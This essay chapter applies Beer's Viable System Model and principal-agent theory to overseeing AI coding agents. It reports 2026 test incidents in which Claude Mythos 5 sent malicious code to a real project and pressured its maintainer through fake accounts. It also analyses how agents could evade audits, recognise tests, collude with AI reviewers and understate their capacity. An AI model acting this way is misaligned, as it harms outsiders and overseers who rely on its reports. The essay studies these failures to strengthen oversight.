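Chile's truck owners opposed the government openly, but a part of an organisation can also work against its overseer while appearing to cooperate. The Viable System Model is much less useful in that case. A part can do this without being hostile, simply by choosing its actions partly based on what the overseer will notice.

Two remarks in Beer's 1989 paper show what he usually expected. One is that even deliberately hidden danger points "tend to signal themselves". He had in mind people who hide things out of embarrassment or self-interest. Such people seldom prepare for an expert visitor, and their colleagues may talk. The other is that members who feel oppressed should by all means get out if they can, and that their leaving makes no difference to the system unless nobody can replace them. This doesn't address a part that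 stays and pretends to cooperate, and a coding agent can't resign in any case.

Beer's audit channel and automatic alarms both allow for units that mislead. He had learned from military research that "foes do not care to make their transformation rules manifest", meaning that an enemy hides what will follow from a given move. He also named the police and the tax authorities as regulators that lack requisite variety. That is only part of their difficulty, because the people they regulate also adapt to them. Tax evaders study the tax rules before deciding what to hide, and burglars wait until the patrol has passed.

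### A game with three hiding places

Suppose an agent on the software company's payments team makes one harmful change a day, in the payments code, the tests or the settings file. The auditor has time to check one of these places before the change goes live, and stops the change only by checking the right one. The three possible changes are the disturbances, and the three possible checks are the responses. A missed change does different harm in each place, so the condition for Ashby's law holds. The law permits perfect regulation here, because 3/3 = 1 and a single outcome, no harm, is possible.

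Whether the auditor achieves this depends on what the auditor and the agent know. If a reliable log records where the change is, the auditor always succeeds. If both choose at the same moment, the auditor can guarantee success a third of the time by picking one of the three places at random, and the agent can prevent a higher rate by doing the same. If the agent sees the auditor's choice first, it uses one of the other two places and the auditor never succeeds. The table also gives the auditor's success rate when the agent can reach fewer places.

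| What each side knows | Three places | Two places | One place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor sees where the change is | Always | Always | Always |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 | Always |
| The agent sees where the auditor will look | Never | Never | Always |

Requisite variety is necessary here, because an auditor who could check only two of the three places would miss some changes even with a perfect log. It is not sufficient, because an auditor who can check any of the three may succeed always, sometimes or never. More variety wouldn't help against an agent that sees the auditor's choice. Even with 300 methods, a hundred for each place, the auditor would fail every time.

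Accidental faults are easier to deal with than deliberate ones. If 80% of accidental faults are in the payments code, an auditor who always checks there finds 80% of them. But an opponent who notices this habit will plant faults elsewhere, and the auditor will find none of those.

In Ashby's scheme, as Beer presents it, the disturbance prompts the response that corrects it. An opponent does the reverse, choosing a disturbance to suit the response. Beer knew that opponents adapt to each other, and remarked in *Brain of the Firm* that each advance in weapons of attack soon produced a matching defence. But his axioms compare only how much variety each side has. His homeostats do let two sides adjust to each other, but a loop between an auditor and an evasive agent is quietest when the auditor finds nothing, which is also what happens when the agent evades every audit.

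### An attack during a British safety test

An AI agent can violate its overseers' expectations without plotting against them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

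In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

To find out why the model had done this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers stopped the task and asked, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they then added a section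 to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task, but they lacked the detailed information about the training needed to confirm this.

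Mythos 5 clearly deceived the maintainer, but it is less clear that it set out to deceive AISI. The result may be much the same for an overseer, who would find an excuse in such an agent's reasoning rather than a plan to deceive. In a similar incident during Anthropic's own testing of Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model had justified it in its reasoning.

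In 100 other simulated exercises, six of the eight models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested showed the same behaviour, trying at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Astra's reasoning usually included a statement that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might act differently on real systems. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack something, and it may not carry over to ordinary programming.

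The people running the tests were partly responsible too. According to The Record, AISI admitted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and several similar ones to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and a failure of operational security. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

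### Do newer models behave better, or recognise tests?

Anthropic's later models attacked much less often, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better alignment or from the models suspecting a test.

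A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then:

misbehaviour in tests = misbehaviour in real work × (1 − share of tests recognised)

A model that misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 2% of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did not misbehave in any of its 300 test runs. If the runs were independent, this would normally put its true rate of misbehaviour below about 1%, but only in situations where it is as likely to suspect a test as it was in those runs.

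*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures Anthropic publishes on models' awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's automated audits, this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model's written reasoning may not reveal this awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for inspecting a model's internals found unwritten suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

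Models also make the opposite mistake of taking real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. At that rate, the software company's agents would make about 30 of their 4,000 daily changes while showing signs of this belief.

### Which of Beer's channels survive?

System 2, which coordinates the agents, relies on each one to announce its plans truthfully and adjust to the others. If an agent working against its overseer announces a false plan, the honest agents will rearrange their work around it. Rules still work if software enforces them without the agent's cooperation. One example is a queue that admits one change at a time, although strictly speaking such a queue is a command rather than coordination.

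The resource bargain relies on the company knowing roughly what a team can do. Suppose the payments agents could repair 60 bugs a day but work as though 45 were their limit. The company agrees to 45, the team delivers 45, and its productivity index is 45/45 = 1, a perfect score. A quarter of its capacity is then free for work nobody asked for. The cap on the computing budget still limits how much of this extra work the agents can do. The company can also give the same bugs to another supplier's model and compare the results.

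Ordinary reports work best when their errors are unrelated to what the overseer wants to know. Extra reports then help, because if five independent reports are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. But if one agent with something to hide writes all five, their agreement will make the false answer look better supported. A company also can't assume that a new version of a model reports as honestly as the old one. In other tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its own reasoning, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. The company can still rely on records that the agents can't write, such as the bank's statement.

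System 3\* should hold up better than the other channels, because it doesn't rely on the part's own account. But it works only if the part behaves the same when nobody is looking or can't tell where the auditor will look. An evasive agent could learn when and where the auditor tends to check and avoid those times and places, but it can't avoid a random draw from work it has already finished. The weakness is coverage. If the auditor reads 20 of 4,000 changes, any single harmful change has a 99.5% chance of escaping the draw.

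The algedonic signal usually depends on data from the unit or on somebody inside it raising the alarm. A unit working against its overseer can stay silent while its own figures look normal. A sensor outside the unit's reach still works. AISI discovered the July incident this way, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already been acting against real people and organisations for some time.

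### When several parts act together

Beer's first axiom depends partly on operating units regulating each other, as when the search team's tests expose a change by the catalogue team. If the agents of both teams act together, the search agents can help conceal the change by adjusting their tests to match it.

Collusion between an agent and its AI reviewer is more dangerous, because people take the reviewer's approval as a sign that all is well. Adding reviewers doesn't protect against collusion if they are copies of one model that always decide alike, nor does it protect against faults that they all miss. The copies can collude without exchanging messages, since they may reach the same conclusion from the same information.

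The company could easily overlook collusion if it measured its reviewers only with planted faults, because that test measures only their mistakes. Two reviewers might miss different planted faults, with almost no correlation between their misses, and still deliberately let through the same few changes from another copy of the model.

Some evidence suggests that agents can cooperate without being asked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one of AISI's runs, an agent left other agents on the same exercise the means to work together and written instructions. The agents were meant to cooperate on the exercise, and no reviewer was involved. The run shows that agents can organise themselves, but not that they would do so against an overseer.

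### A theory that expects conflicting interests

Principal-agent theory, which economists developed mainly from the 1970s, concerns an overseer (the "principal"), such as an employer, who relies on an agent with different interests and better information. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts for someone else.) The agent may hide its actions, such as careless work, or hide what it knows, as the payments agents do when they understate their capacity.

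The theory looks for terms that make good work pay for the agent. Suppose that careful work costs a contractor £300 a month in extra effort and raises the chance of a month without faults from 60% to 90%. A bonus b for each faultless month makes care worthwhile if:

0.9b − 300 ≥ 0.6b, so b ≥ £1,000

In principal-agent theory, an employer who pays a contractor for results doesn't need to watch the work. Beer's resource bargain also rewards results, but he paid less attention to what a lead might gain by misstating them. For Beer, a member who leaves usually makes no difference, whereas in the theory the agent's chance of a better job elsewhere sets the minimum the principal must offer. Beer also asks whether the principal can cope with all the information that arrives, which simple versions of the theory assume.

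Principal-agent theory is difficult to apply to AI because it requires knowing something about what the agent wants. An AI agent has no use for a £1,000 bonus, and the closest equivalent is the reward it receives in training. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about the training, that reward was part of the problem, because it favoured finished tasks over sound reasoning. The theory predicts this, because an agent rewarded for what the principal can easily measure will neglect the rest of its work.

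Penalties run into a similar difficulty. If an audit catches a harmful change with probability p, and the agent gains g from the change, a penalty F deters it only if:

p · F > g

If cheating has a 0.5% chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than 200 times the gain to deter it. A contractor might lose a career over one fraudulent change, but nobody knows what loss would have the same effect on an AI agent. Principal-agent theory's remedy for collusion is to pay a supervisor more for exposing a fault than the agent could offer for silence, and it fails for the same reason. The theory is therefore more useful for finding where interests may conflict than for setting rewards and penalties.

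### How much do general repairs help?

Preparing for an outside audit can lead a company to find problems that its own search missed. In July 2026, after an AI agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company identified them only in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An auditor who receives only what the company's own search turns up will miss whatever that search missed, so the auditor should be able to ask for the underlying records.

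With three places to hide, unpredictable checks raise the auditor's success rate in the game from zero to at most one in three. They work best on real work the agent has already finished, because there is then no test for it to recognise. Planted tests are still necessary for rare events, and they can be realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding work that four models couldn't reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage. That was in April, and later models may recognise such tests.

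A part and its reviewer are less likely to accept the same excuse if they are dissimilar. Anthropic's wider search used a dissimilar reviewer in its first stage, which looked for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, regardless of the model's explanation. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage flagged, and might have found another Claude's excuses persuasive. A reviewer from another supplier should help somewhat, but it is no guarantee, because all the models that Järviniemi and colleagues questioned, including OpenAI's, gave some invalid arguments. The software company could also have its reviewer judge what an agent did before it reads the agent's explanation.

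Limiting what a part can do is the most reliable repair, because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the part's intentions. In the game, an agent that can reach only one place always loses, even if it knows the auditor's plans. AISI has concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Its follow-up exercises suggest that obstacles work. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm to others. This implies that it would attack more often where the barriers were lower.

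People can also set limits wrongly. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. A company should therefore test its limits by trying to get past them before an agent does.

Limits also make agents less useful, because an agent that can do no harm can usually do little work. The payments agents, for example, must be able to change the payments code. The software company could still ask its bank to reject a second refund for the same purchase, whatever the shop's code requests. This would prevent duplicate refunds from both careless and scheming agents, but the agents could still do other kinds of harm through the payments code.
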